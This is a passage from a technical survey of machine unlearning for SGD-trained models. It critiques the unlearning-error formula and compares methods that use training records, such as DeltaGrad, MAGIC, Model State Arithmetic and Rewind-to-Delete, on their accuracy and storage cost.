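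| 160 combinations of settings | Both classifiers, CIFAR-10 | 0.90 |
| 160 combinations of settings | Both classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 0.88 |

The 160 combinations, counted across both datasets, differ in the amount of earlier training, the minibatch size, the penalty, the network and the number of examples used to compute each Hessian. They all use the same learning rate, so this test could not have exposed the missing factor.

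The two correlations for $t$ are the weakest evidence in the table, because both quantities grow as training goes on, and any two quantities that do so will correlate. For example, suppose we delete the 10 from the one-weight model as before, but training continues for up to 19 steps after the 10. The verification error after $n$ of these steps is $1 - 0.9^n$. Its correlation with the step count $n$ over this range is 0.97, even though the 10's real influence fades with each step.

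The 160 combinations are better evidence because they vary other settings as well as the length of training. But minibatch size changes the number of steps in an epoch, and the penalty changes how far the weights move in general.

Another result casts doubt on whether $e$ specifically measures what single-gradient unlearning leaves behind. Thudi and colleagues repeated the comparison with *amnesiac unlearning*, which adds back the recorded updates from every minibatch that contained the deleted example. Across 104 combinations of settings, the correlations were 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.81 on CIFAR-100. They suggest that the formula may therefore be useful for other methods. But amnesiac unlearning subtracts a different quantity from the weights, and their lemma does not cover it. If $e$ predicts the distance about equally well for both methods, it may just track how far apart the weights of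 any two similar training runs end up.

The design of the test supports that reading. The model in step 3 has skipped one minibatch only once. Except when $N = 0$, earlier training had already used the images in that minibatch, and stretches longer than an epoch use them again. The model also has the same starting weights and data order as the original run. A model retrained from a new random start could be much further away, however good the removal is.

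The correction may have been very small, because a model that has learned the minibatch well has a gradient close to zero on it at $w_t$. The multiplier $\eta / b$ may also be too small. The skipped step moved the weights by $\eta$ times the minibatch's gradient. If that gradient is an average over the minibatch, as in ordinary SGD, then multiplying by $\eta / b$ undoes only about $1/b$ of the step, even before accounting for the change in weights since then.

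Thudi and colleagues do not report the distance between the retrained model and the trained model before correction, so their experiments do not show whether single-gradient unlearning brought the model any closer to the retrained one. The experiments do support the claim that $e$ predicts how far apart two runs end up when one of them skips a minibatch.

### Training a model to move less

Since $e$ depends on known quantities, an owner can try to reduce them during training. Stopping earlier lowers $e$ but also lowers accuracy. Thudi and colleagues also tried $\ell_2$ regularization, which penalizes large weights, and found no consistent benefit. After 20 epochs of earlier training on CIFAR-10, a penalty of 0.01 raised ResNet-18's $e$ from 161 to 421. A penalty of 0.1 lowered it to 87 and raised accuracy from 76.6% to 78.0%, but the same penalty raised VGG-19's $e$ from 109 to 176.

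Their own proposal is the *standard deviation loss*. A classifier produces one raw score per class before it turns the scores into probabilities. The new loss adds a penalty for spread among these scores:

$$L_{SD} = L + \gamma \sqrt{\frac{1}{c} \sum_{k=1}^{c} (z_k - \mu)^2}$$

Here $L$ is the usual loss, $z_k$ is the score for class $k$, $c$ is the number of classes, $\mu$ is the average score, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

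With the usual loss, a model can always do slightly better on an example by pushing the right score further above the others, so the weights keep moving. With the penalty, the loss is lowest at a finite gap between the scores, so the weights can settle. For one example and two classes, if the right score is ahead by $s$, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-s}) + \gamma s / 2$. This is lowest when the model gives the wrong class a probability of $\gamma / 2$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the loss starts to rise once the model is more than 95% confident. With $\gamma = 1$, the loss is lowest when both classes get the same score, so learning the example brings no benefit.

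For the image classifiers, the accuracy lost by reducing $e$ depended on the network. After 10 epochs of earlier training on CIFAR-10, with $\gamma = 5$, ResNet-18's $e$ fell from 132 to 98 over the next epoch and its accuracy fell from 77.1% to 73.2%. VGG-19's $e$ fell from 142 to 113, and its accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. Much larger reductions in $e$ made both models far less accurate. With $\gamma = 20$, ResNet-18's $e$ fell to 11.5 and its accuracy to 34.7%. The reduction in $e$ also shrank as the weights settled. For VGG-19, $\gamma = 5$ reduced $e$ by 20% after 10 epochs of earlier training and by 4% after 30.

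A moderate penalty worked much better on DistilBERT, cutting $e$ from 85.1 to 8.9 and verification error from 4.35 to 0.57 while accuracy stayed at 92.1%. At stronger penalties, the formula stopped tracking the distance. Between two of them, $e$ fell from 5.6 to 2.6, but verification error rose from 0.43 to 0.48 and accuracy dropped from 87.2% to 85.0%. The overall correlation is still 0.998 because the few large values dominate it.

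Thudi and colleagues found that the penalty left the curvature almost unchanged and worked by shortening the distance from $w_0$ to $w_t$. This makes a lower verification error harder to interpret. If every run moves less, any two runs from the same start will probably end closer together, including the trained and retrained models, even before the trained model is corrected.

### No consistent link to membership inference

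Thudi and colleagues tested whether models with a smaller verification error also reveal less about whether they had trained on the deleted example, as they should if a small error means that little of the example remains. They used 27 sets of three models, each consisting of an original model, one corrected by amnesiac unlearning and a retrained one. For each corrected model, they computed a *privacy risk score*, an estimate of the probability that the deleted example was in the training data. The correlation between this score and verification error should have been positive, but it was −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100.

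In a separate test, single-gradient unlearning roughly halved the score of models trained with the usual loss. Among models trained with the standard deviation loss, a stronger penalty greatly reduced verification error but had no consistent effect on the score.

The score may be partly to blame, because it applies the same rule to all pictures in a class. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) compared attacks that treat all examples alike with attacks fitted to each example separately, and found that attacks that treat all examples alike make unlearning methods look much more private than they are. The test also didn't subtract the retrained model's score on the same picture from the corrected model's score, and that baseline can be far from zero. In *Deep Unlearn* (2024), a comparison of 18 unlearning methods, a simple attack on ResNet-18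 classed 10% of the deleted pictures as training data in all ten retrained models, although none of those models had trained on them.

The result means that a model's owner cannot cite a small verification error as evidence that membership inference would fail, but it does not prove that verification error is a bad measure.

### What an auditor could learn from the formula

An owner can compute $e$ before unlearning anything, which Thudi and colleagues count as an advantage. But an auditor cannot use $e$ to tell whether the owner deleted the data, because an owner who ignored the deletion request would report the same $e$ as one who carried it out.

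The formula also gives the same value for every example in a run. The cat mislabelled as a chair gets the same $e$ as an ordinary picture of a cat. Even for a single example, it can rank runs the wrong way round. The three-step runs from the previous section show this, with the missing factor restored:

| Order | Verification error after removing the 10 | Unlearning error $e$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 4 | 0.190 | 0.139 |
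| 2, 10, 4 | 0.118 | 0.146 |
| 2, 4, 10 | 0.058 | 0.152 |

Moving the 10 to the end cuts the verification error by more than two thirds but raises $e$, because the weight travels slightly further.

A careless or dishonest owner could also lower $e$ by choosing a later checkpoint as $w_0$, even if most uses of the deleted example came before it. The expansion covers only the steps after $w_0$, and in the experiments it started after as many as 80 epochs of training on the same data. An auditor would have to insist on a $w_0$ that the example had not yet influenced, and would need the training record to check this.

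Even an auditor who could measure verification error directly would not know what value to accept. Thudi and colleagues say they can tell how far an error has fallen from a baseline but "do not have a scale of how much is enough". They leave that threshold to depend on the application. Hayes and colleagues make the same objection.

The usual distance between retrained models would provide a scale, but *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) suggests that one retraining run is not enough to estimate it. The paper applied the same unlearning methods to versions of a small Llama language model trained with different random seeds. With gradient ascent, scores for forgetting and general usefulness covered nearly the whole possible range.

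### Later use and criticism

Some later work extends the formula without testing again how well it predicts the distance to a retrained model. *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adapts it to networks in which the owner has permanently set many weights to zero. Fewer weights can then change, so the estimate is smaller. The adapted formula keeps the factor $\eta^2$. In the paper's experiments, approximate unlearning came closer to retraining on such networks, but closeness was measured by accuracy and membership inference. *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* (2025) derives a similar bound, which also includes a largest singular value, for the choice of which weights to remove.

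Distance has been a poor measure of unlearning in broad comparisons. *Deep Unlearn* measured how far each unlearned ResNet-18 was from the original and the retrained model. None came close to the retrained weights, and most stayed nearer to the original. Methods at similar distances also performed very differently. This was partly because the methods shrank the weights by different amounts as they ran, which changes distances for reasons unrelated to the deleted data.

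Researchers still disagree about whether to use the distance between weights as a measure of unlearning. *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (2026) calls it "common but flawed" and compares output probabilities instead. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) defends measures based on loss and distance, chiefly because much earlier work relies on them, including theory for linear models. Earlier use is a weak reason to choose an audit measure, though distances are useful in theory because one can calculate with them. *SUPREME* (2026), a framework for testing unlearning on image models, reports the distance between weights alongside differences in outputs, accuracy and membership inference.

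Two of the original formula's developers have since worked on a measure that does depend on the deleted example. In *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025) record the size of an example's gradient at 35 checkpoints and combine the results into a *privacy loss*. For training with added random noise, they prove that the privacy loss limits how much the distribution of trained models can change when the example is absent. They also prove an upper bound on the number of further training steps on the remaining data needed to make the model forget the example. This bound grows with the logarithm of the privacy loss.

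To test the prediction, Sepahvand and colleagues ranked examples by privacy loss and formed five sets of 1,000, from easy to hard. They then continued training ResNet-18 models without each set until accuracy and membership inference came within 5% of the retrained models' results. Sets with a higher privacy loss took longer to reach that point, even under ordinary SGD, for which the proof does not hold. The theory is much weaker for deleting many examples at once. When they computed the existing bounds for whole sets, the bounds did not distinguish between sets that took clearly different times to forget.

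The same paper replaces verification error with a *loss barrier*, the largest rise in loss along a straight line between two models' weights, after matching their internal units so that differences in unit order don't count. It also measures the barrier between pairs of retrained models to provide the missing scale. Before unlearning, the barrier to a retrained model was higher for the harder sets. Afterwards, it was about as high as the barrier between two retrained models. Sepahvand and colleagues treat a barrier that differs from this baseline as a sign of failure, but a matching barrier does not prove success. Computing the baseline requires several retrained models, so the method is better suited to research on unlearning than to checking a single deletion.

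## Methods that follow the actual path of training

The expansion around the starting weights $w_0$ fails in long runs because it computes every gradient and Hessian at a point that training soon leaves. An owner who kept a detailed training record can compute them at the weights SGD visited. This gives a better estimate of what a deleted example did to the model, but for a single deletion the calculation takes longer than replaying the run. Most methods therefore approximate this calculation, do it in advance, or use it to predict a model's outputs without changing the model.

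### Following one example through a run

Suppose SGD used an example $z$ once, at step $s$. Imagine a second run with the same starting weights and the same minibatches in the same order, but without $z$. The two runs are identical until step $s$, where the second one lacks $z$'s share of the update. Just after that step, their weights differ by $\frac{\eta}{b}\nabla \ell(w_s; z)$.

At each later step, both runs use the same minibatch at slightly different weights. Their gradients differ by roughly $H_k$ times the gap, where $H_k$ now means the Hessian of minibatch $k$ at the visited weights $w_k$. Each step therefore multiplies the gap by $I - \eta H_k$. After $t$ steps,

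$$w'_t - w_t \approx \frac{\eta}{b}\,(I - \eta H_{t-1}) \cdots (I - \eta H_{s+1})\,\nabla \ell(w_s; z)$$

where $w'_t$ are the weights of the second run. If SGD used $z$ in several epochs, each use contributes one such term. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, derived this formula and called the gap the example's *SGD-influence*. In their second run, a minibatch that has lost $z$ still divides by $b$, so the remaining examples keep their original weight.

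In the three-step run on 10, 2 and 4, the formula gives exactly the retrained weight, 0.58, wherever the 10 comes in the order. It uses the weight at which SGD computed the gradient for the 10 and accounts for the later steps, while single-gradient unlearning does neither. The match is exact only because the loss is quadratic.

### When an example's effect shrinks or grows

Along a direction in which the loss has curvature $\lambda$, each step multiplies the gap by $1 - \eta\lambda$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 1,000 later steps, small differences in curvature matter a great deal:

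| Curvature | Factor per step | Effect left after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.995 | 0.7% |
| 0.0001 | 0.99999 | 99% |
| −0.05 | 1.005 | 147 times the original |

Very strong positive curvature also amplifies the gap. At this learning rate, a curvature above 20 makes the factor less than $-1$, so the gap changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step.

A convex loss has no negative curvature, so with a moderate learning rate an example's effect can't grow. Neural networks do have directions of negative curvature, where the effect can grow and the approximation's errors grow with it. Each step's linear estimate is off by an amount roughly proportional to the square of the gap, and the factors from later steps multiply that error.

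The formula also uses Hessians only from the original run. If the weights pass near a ridge between two valleys of the loss, leaving out $z$ could send the run into the other valley. The recorded Hessians describe the valley the original run entered, so they can't be used to predict where the run without $z$ would end.

Hara and colleagues prove only loose bounds on the error of their estimate. For non-convex losses, the bound grows exponentially with the product of the learning rate, the maximum curvature and the number of steps. With a learning rate of 0.01, a maximum curvature of 10 and 1,000 steps, it contains a factor of about $10^{41}$. Even for strongly convex losses, they bound the length of the example's true effect by some $h$ and the error of their estimate by a little over $\sqrt{2}\,h$. Estimating every effect as zero would have a better guarantee, an error of at most $h$. Only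 experiments can show how accurate the formula is in practice.

### Methods that change the model

*Amnesiac unlearning* subtracts every update that involved the deleted example and ignores the later factors. In *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020), the owner logs these updates during training, along with the examples in each minibatch.

In the three-step run, with minibatches of one, this leaves an error of 0.19 if the 10 came first, 0.098 if it came second and none if it came last. The logged update uses the right gradient, so all the error comes from the later steps. Graves and colleagues acknowledge that later updates would have been different without the deleted minibatch.

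Larger minibatches add another problem, since deleting one example from a minibatch of 64 also subtracts the contributions of the other 63. Graves and colleagues found that accuracy held up when they removed 1% of the updates or less, but dropped quickly beyond that. With 50,000 pictures and minibatches of 64, deleting eight pictures from different minibatches is enough to reach 1%. A little further training restored the accuracy.

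Graves and colleagues tested for forgetting with a membership inference attack on a classifier of small images. Before deletion, the attack flagged 97% of the target examples as training data. Immediately after amnesiac unlearning, it flagged none. They compared this result with further training of the existing model on the remaining data, but not with a model trained from scratch without the deleted examples. An attack on such a model usually flags some of those examples by mistake, so a rate of exactly zero may be too low.

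*DeltaGrad*, by contrast, approximates a complete replay. Wu, Dobriban and Davidson (2020), in *DeltaGrad*, save the weights and the gradient at every step of the original run. They then run training again without the deleted examples, but avoid computing most of the gradients:

1. Take the saved gradient for this step.
2. Correct it for the gap between the old and new weights. The correction is a Hessian-vector product, which DeltaGrad estimates from how gradients changed between a few earlier pairs of points.
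3. Subtract the gradients of the deleted examples, which takes little time because there are few of them.
4. Every few steps, compute the gradient on the remaining data exactly, to limit the build-up of errors.

Wu and colleagues measured verification error directly, and also how far the uncorrected model was from the retrained one, which Thudi and colleagues did not report. In logistic regression, with up to 1% of the data deleted, DeltaGrad's weights ended within 0.0001 of the retrained weights, at least ten times closer than the original model's. After 100 deletions, made one at a time, from a dataset of handwritten digits, DeltaGrad's weights were still only 0.00014 from the retrained weights, compared with 0.005 for the original model's.

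This accuracy depends on favourable conditions. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, and the bound for SGD includes a term that shrinks only with the fourth root of the minibatch size. The logistic regression experiments used minibatches of 10,200 or more, and in one case a minibatch held 16,384 of the 20,242 training examples.

DeltaGrad was 1.6 to 6.5 times faster than retraining on logistic regression, but only 1.4 times faster on a small neural network. To handle the network's non-convex loss, Wu and colleagues computed exact gradients throughout the first quarter of training, at every second step afterwards, and wherever the loss was not locally convex. The more often DeltaGrad must compute exact gradients, the closer it comes to ordinary retraining.

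*Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, by Qiao and colleagues, estimates each training example's effect before any deletion request arrives. The owner keeps a separate vector for each example, with one entry per model weight. When SGD uses the example, the owner adds the new gap to the example's vector, and at each later step multiplies the vector by $I - \eta H_k$. At the end of training, the vector estimates the example's total effect on the weights. To delete the example, the owner adds its vector to the weights, along with random noise to hide the remaining error.

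Deletion is almost instant, but preparing for it by tracking every example in a large dataset takes far more computation than training, because each vector needs a Hessian-vector product at every later step. The method makes more sense if the owner can predict which examples people are likely to want deleted. It also relies on the same linear approximation as SGD-influence, so non-convex training limits both methods in the same way.

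### Methods that predict what a removal would do

The owner can compute the product in the formula from either end. Working forwards from the deleted example's gradient gives the change in every weight, which is needed to remove the example. Working backwards starts from the gradient of one output, such as the loss on a particular test picture. At each step, combining the result with the gradients of the examples in that minibatch gives their effects on the output. One backward pass gives the effects of all the training examples on a single output, but it doesn't produce a new set of weights.

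Researchers call this task *data attribution*. It helps find mislabelled examples or explain a model's mistakes. For someone who wants their data removed, it only estimates how some output would change if the model's owner removed the data.

Hara and colleagues use the backward pass. They store the weights, learning rate and minibatch at every training step, then go backward through the steps, computing one Hessian-vector product for each. To test the predictions, they trained models on 200 examples and retrained each model 200 times, leaving out a different example each time. They compared the predicted and actual changes in loss with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orderings agree completely.

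For logistic regression, tau was between 0.93 and 0.95. For a small neural network, it was 0.75 on census data but only 0.45 on handwritten digits and on newsgroup posts. A tau of 0.45 means the prediction was right about which example had the larger effect in about 72% of pairs. These results were still better than with *influence functions*, an older method that assumes training has reached a minimum of the loss and uses only the final weights.

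Hara and colleagues also tried going back through only the last epoch. This worked about as well for finding harmful training examples, but it provides little evidence about full removal, because in the main experiment they retrained the models with the harmful examples for 19 epochs and left those examples out only in the twentieth.

Storing every step is impractical for large models. SOURCE, introduced by Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, needs only a few checkpoints, six in their experiments. It divides the run into segments and assumes that the average gradient and Hessian stay the same within each one. The product of $K$ factors in a segment then becomes a simple exponential. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, the part of an existing effect that survives the segment is

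$$e^{-\eta K \sigma}$$

After 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, about 90% of a training example's initial effect on the weights remains in a direction where the curvature is 0.01, and less than 0.01% remains where the curvature is 1.

Negative curvature would make this exponential explode, so Bae and colleagues replace the Hessian with a related matrix that has no negative eigenvalues. This makes the calculation stable, but it prevents SOURCE from representing an effect that grows during training. SOURCE also estimates the average effect over many possible data orders, not the effect in the order actually used. Bae and colleagues report that it predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods, on models with up to 120 million parameters. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) aims to make the Hessian calculations in this family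 of methods more accurate.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives the most accurate predictions. It fixes the model's starting weights and the data order, so the predictions are about how this particular model would have turned out with different training data. It gives every training example a weight of 1 and computes exactly how an output would change if that weight fell slightly. The calculation works backwards through the whole training run and handles optimizers such as Adam. It recomputes most intermediate states as needed, so it stores only a handful at a time.

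Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data, retrained, and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance. Predictions for real training runs can evidently be much more accurate than Hara and colleagues' worst-case bound guarantees.

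But MAGIC is exact only for *slight* changes in an example's weight. Removing an example changes its weight from 1 to 0, and the predictions got worse as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%. The method also requires *smooth* training, in which small changes to the example weights cause only small changes in this derivative. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then cannot account for the data used in those steps, which could matter for a deletion request.

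Predicting each output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one deletion, retraining takes less computation and gives the owner a usable model as well as all of its outputs. Ilyas and Engstrom list unlearning among the possible uses of MAGIC. In principle, an owner could fine-tune a model until its outputs matched the predictions, but predicting even ten outputs would take as long as training 30 to 50 models.

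MAGIC's predictions could be more useful for checking a removal. MAGIC estimates what a retrained model's loss on a deleted example would be, which is the baseline for judging whether the audited model's loss is suspiciously low. However, MAGIC was tested on predicting losses for test examples, so its accuracy on deleted training examples is still unknown.

### Subtracting a change learned from an earlier checkpoint

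*Model State Arithmetic* avoids Hessians and works on large language models. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, take a checkpoint $w_c$ from before the model saw the data to delete, which they call the *forget set*. They fine-tune this checkpoint on the forget set to get weights $w_f$, and subtract the change from the final model:

$$w'' = w_t - \alpha\,(w_f - w_c)$$

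The multiplier $\alpha$ controls how much to subtract. If the owner also has a sample of the data to keep, it can fine-tune $w_c$ on that sample and add some of the resulting change to protect the model's other abilities.

This method resembles single-gradient unlearning, with many gradient steps instead of one. It uses the training record to choose a checkpoint but does not follow the training steps after that checkpoint. It assumes that the forget set moved the real model in about the same direction as it moves the checkpoint, and it relies on $\alpha$ to correct for how later training changed the effect.

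Rezaei and colleagues tested it on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about 200 fictional authors and must then forget some of them. For each question, they used the language model GPT-4o to judge whether the unlearned model's answer was closest in meaning to the true answer, the retrained model's answer or one of several wrong answers. The results below are for OLMo-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, after deletion of 20 authors. NPO and RMU are common methods that use only the final model.

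| Model | Deleted authors: true answer not the closest | Deleted authors: retrained model's answer the closest | Kept authors: answer preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 19% | 14% | 94% |
| Retrained | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Checkpoint just before TOFU | 84% | 42% | 82% |
| About 100 billion tokens earlier | 82% | 45% | 83% |
| About 3.5 trillion tokens earlier | 78% | 31% | 64% |
| NPO | 71% | 30% | 76% |
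| RMU | 92% | 8% | 94% |

RMU did best at hiding the true answers and preserving other answers, but its answers about deleted authors rarely resembled the retrained model's. It often refused to answer, and a refusal can reveal that the authors were in the forget set. Model State Arithmetic came much closer, but its answers still differed from the retrained model's on more than half of the questions.

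Its score may also be somewhat inflated. Rezaei and colleagues chose the multipliers using a validation score that included agreement with the retrained model's answers, which an owner with a real deletion request would not have. They tuned the competing methods with the same score, so the comparison between methods is reasonable.

RESTOR, the second benchmark, trains a model on false information about well-known people and things, then tests whether unlearning restores its original knowledge. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the false information lowered accuracy from 64.8% to 44.3%. Model State Arithmetic brought it back to 64.0%, while the best competing method reached 49.2%.

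That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Llama model's last stage of training used only the data to be deleted, and the checkpoint came from just before that stage. Repeating the stage and subtracting the change with $\alpha = 1$ takes the model almost back to the checkpoint, which is also the reference model in this test. The results with older checkpoints are better evidence. On OLMo-2-7B, accuracy had fallen from 49.8% to 37.6%. Using the nearest checkpoint restored it to 47.8%, and using one from about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier restored it to 45.7%.

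In the third benchmark, MUSE-Books, the model has to forget 4 of 29 books. One of the tests is a membership inference attack, which scores 1 if it always ranks the deleted books as more likely to be training data than unseen text, and 0 if it always ranks them as less likely. OLMo-2-7B scored 1.00 before unlearning, and the retrained model scored 0.45. Model State Arithmetic scored 0.37 with the nearest checkpoint, but 0.04 with one from after about 2.2 trillion tokens of training.

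In their table, Rezaei and colleagues count any score below the retrained model's as full success. But a score of 0.04 means an attacker could identify the deleted books almost perfectly by reversing the test. Rezaei and colleagues' separate measure of privacy leakage detects this problem. The method did better on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scoring 0.52 compared with the retrained model's 0.51.

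How old the checkpoint can be therefore depends on the data. False facts seem to leave a distinctive change that even an old checkpoint can reproduce, while forgetting authors and books works better with a recent one. The checkpoint must also come from before the model was first trained on the data. Rezaei and colleagues trained a smaller Llama model on TOFU, then on web text, then on TOFU again. Checkpoints from before the first round on TOFU worked much better than those from between the two rounds. If a text appears all over the web, the model's owner may have no checkpoint that is both early enough and recent enough to be useful, and would need a detailed training record to find out.

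### What each method needs

The methods need very different amounts of storage. The table below estimates the storage for the 7,812-step run from *Unrolling SGD*, assuming a ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights at four bytes each, and 50,000 training images. The last column gives results from each method's own tests against retraining, which used different models and measures.

| Method | Storage | Computation | Result compared with retraining |
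|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesiac unlearning | 340 GB | One subtraction per affected minibatch | No comparison with training from scratch |
| DeltaGrad | 690 GB | 15–70% of retraining time | Weights at least 10 times closer than before, for logistic regression |
| Hessian-free online unlearning | 2.2 TB | One addition, after long preparation | Closer with smaller learning rates |
| SGD-influence | 340 GB | One backward pass per output | Kendall's tau of 0.45–0.75 for small networks |
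| SOURCE | 0.3 GB | About six times that of influence functions | Better predictions than earlier methods |
| MAGIC | About 0.6 GB | 3–5 training runs per output | Rank correlation of 0.96–0.97 with 1% removed |
| Model State Arithmetic | 0.04 GB | Fine-tuning on the forget set and a similar amount of other data | Same answer as the retrained model on 42–45% of TOFU questions, with recent checkpoints |

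A checkpoint of a language model with 7 billion weights takes 14 GB at two bytes per weight, so saving one at each of a million steps would take 14 million GB. Rezaei and colleagues know of no one who has applied amnesiac unlearning to a large language model, and doubt that it is feasible. Model State Arithmetic needs only the occasional checkpoints that developers routinely save. But none of its tests measures the distance to the retrained weights, and it has no certificate bounding how much of the deleted data's influence remains.

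## Rewinding a training run and replaying it without the deleted examples

An owner can return to an earlier point in the run and train again from there without the deleted example, rather than estimate where training would have ended without it. If that point comes before SGD first used the example, the result is a retrained model, not an approximation of one. The owner normally does this by loading a checkpoint. Without a checkpoint, the only way back is to undo the training steps one by one, starting from the final weights.

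### Running SGD backwards

A step of plain SGD moves the weights from $w_t$ to $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L_t(w_t)$. Rearranging gives

$$w_t = w_{t+1} + \eta \nabla L_t(w_t)$$

The unknown $w_t$ appears on both sides, so the owner has to solve an equation at every step. Using the gradient at $w_{t+1}$ instead would be easier, but that is gradient ascent, which recovers the earlier weights only approximately. The three-step run on 10, 2 and 4 ended at 1.39. Solving the equation for each step recovers the earlier weights exactly, as 1.1, 1 and 0. Gradient ascent on the same examples gives 1.129, 1.042 and 0.146.

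Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, solve the equation by turning it into a minimization:

$$w_t = \arg\min_x \left\{ -L_t(x) + \frac{1}{2\eta} \lVert x - w_{t+1} \rVert^2 \right\}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the equation above. The second term is bowl-shaped, with its minimum at $w_{t+1}$. If the learning rate is below $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the maximum curvature of the loss, the bowl's curvature outweighs that of the loss term, and there is a single minimum that ordinary gradient descent can find. With a higher learning rate, reversal may be impossible. In the one-weight model, where the curvature is 1, a learning rate of 1 moves the weight to the example wherever it started, so the new weight contains no information about the old one.

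Rounding errors grow during reversal even at low learning rates. Each backward step in the one-weight model divides by 0.9, which enlarges any rounding error by 11%. After 100 steps, the error is about 38,000 times as large. Reversal amplifies errors fastest along the directions where training shrinks differences fastest.

Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, found a way to reverse SGD with momentum exactly. They wanted to compute how the final loss depends on settings such as the learning rate, without storing every intermediate state. With momentum, training keeps a velocity $v$ alongside the weights:

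$$v_{t+1} = \gamma v_t - (1 - \gamma) \nabla L_t(w_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta v_{t+1}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the momentum setting, often 0.9. Subtracting $\eta v_{t+1}$ from the weights gives $w_t$. One can then compute the gradient at $w_t$ and solve for $v_t$, which involves dividing by $\gamma$.

In exact arithmetic this works perfectly. On a real computer, multiplying the velocity by 0.9 pushes its last digits off the end, and dividing by 0.9 later does not bring them back. The errors then grow with every backward step. Maclaurin and colleagues argue that some loss is unavoidable, because training ideally brings many different starting points to the same solution and so has to discard information about where it started. Their remedy is to save the lost digits. They store velocities as integers and write 0.9 as 9/10. For a velocity of 57, one multiplication by 0.9 goes like this:

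1. Divide 57 by 10, which gives 5 with remainder 7. Put the 7 in a buffer.
2. Multiply 5 by 9, which gives 45.
3. Since 45 is a multiple of 9, any number from 0 to 8 can be added and later recovered as a remainder. Take the 7 back out of the buffer and add it, which gives 52.

The exact product is 51.3, so 52 is close enough for training. To reverse the step, divide 52 by 9, which gives 5 with remainder 7, and compute $5 \times 10 + 7 = 57$. The velocity holds most of the information that would otherwise be lost, and the buffer grows by $\log_2(10/9) \approx 0.15$ bits per weight per step. Storing a new 32-bit number per weight at each step would take about 200 times as much space. For the 7,812-step ResNet-18 run, the buffer would take about 1.6 GB, compared with 340 GB for a checkpoint at every step.

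Reversal is still a poor way to delete data. Each backward step needs the gradient on the original minibatch, including the deleted example, so the owner has to keep that example until the reversal has passed its first use. With the buffer method, the recomputed gradients must also match the originals bit for bit. Reversing the whole run takes about as long as the original training, whereas a saved checkpoint loads almost instantly. Mu and Klabjan suggest reversal only for models without a suitable checkpoint, and they would do it once, before any deletion request arrives.

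### Going back part of the way

Rewind-to-Delete goes back a limited number of steps and covers the remaining influence with noise:

1. Train for $T$ steps on all $n$ examples, and save the weights from $K$ steps before the end. Add random noise to the final weights and put the result into use.
2. When a request arrives to delete $m$ examples, load the saved weights.
3. Take $K$ steps on the remaining $n - m$ examples.
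4. Add fresh noise of the same size, and use these weights from then on.

The saved weights depend on the deleted examples because each of the first $T - K$ steps of full-batch gradient descent used the whole dataset. The noise therefore has to hide the distance between the rewound model and a retrained one.

Mu and Klabjan bound this distance in two stages. During the first $T - K$ steps, the original run has different gradients from a retrained run, so each step can add to the gap and also stretch the gap that already exists. During the last $K$ steps, both runs use the same data. Nothing new adds to the gap, but the steps can still stretch it. If no example's gradient is longer than $G$ and the learning rate is at most about $1/(2\beta)$, the method gives certified unlearning for $\varepsilon \le 1$ with noise of standard deviation

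$$\sigma = \frac{2mG}{\beta n} \cdot h(K) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{2 \ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}, \qquad h(K) = \left[ \left(1 + \frac{\eta \beta n}{n - m}\right)^{T-K} - 1 \right] (1 + \eta\beta)^K$$

At $K = T$ the noise is zero and the method is the same as retraining. For smaller $K$, the owner must redo many steps for a modest reduction in noise. Suppose $\eta\beta = 0.01$, the run has 1,000 steps and the deleted share is tiny. Halving the noise, compared with no rewinding, requires going back 930 steps. In a longer run, the owner could still skip only the first 70 or so steps to get the same reduction. Under the bound, each later step can widen the gap by 1%, so most of the final gap comes from the earliest steps, and the owner has to go back far enough to redo nearly all of them.

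The noise is also far too large for a usable network. Mu and Klabjan trained a network with 136,386 weights to predict whether a hospital patient would stay longer than a week. They report $\eta = 0.01$, $\beta = 0.2065$ and $G = 0.5946$ for a run of roughly 3,600 steps. With 1% of the data deleted, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 250 on every weight, even after replaying 90% of the run. Weights in such a network are usually well below 1. They used a standard deviation of 0.01 in their main comparisons, and they acknowledge that their models were reasonably accurate only at very high values of $\varepsilon$.

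The constants are also uncertain, because the proof requires limits on gradient length and curvature that hold everywhere, but the experiments estimate them from sampled points, which may miss the true maximum. The printed formula for estimating $\beta$ divides the change in weights by the change in gradient, which is the inverse of the correct ratio and may be a misprint.

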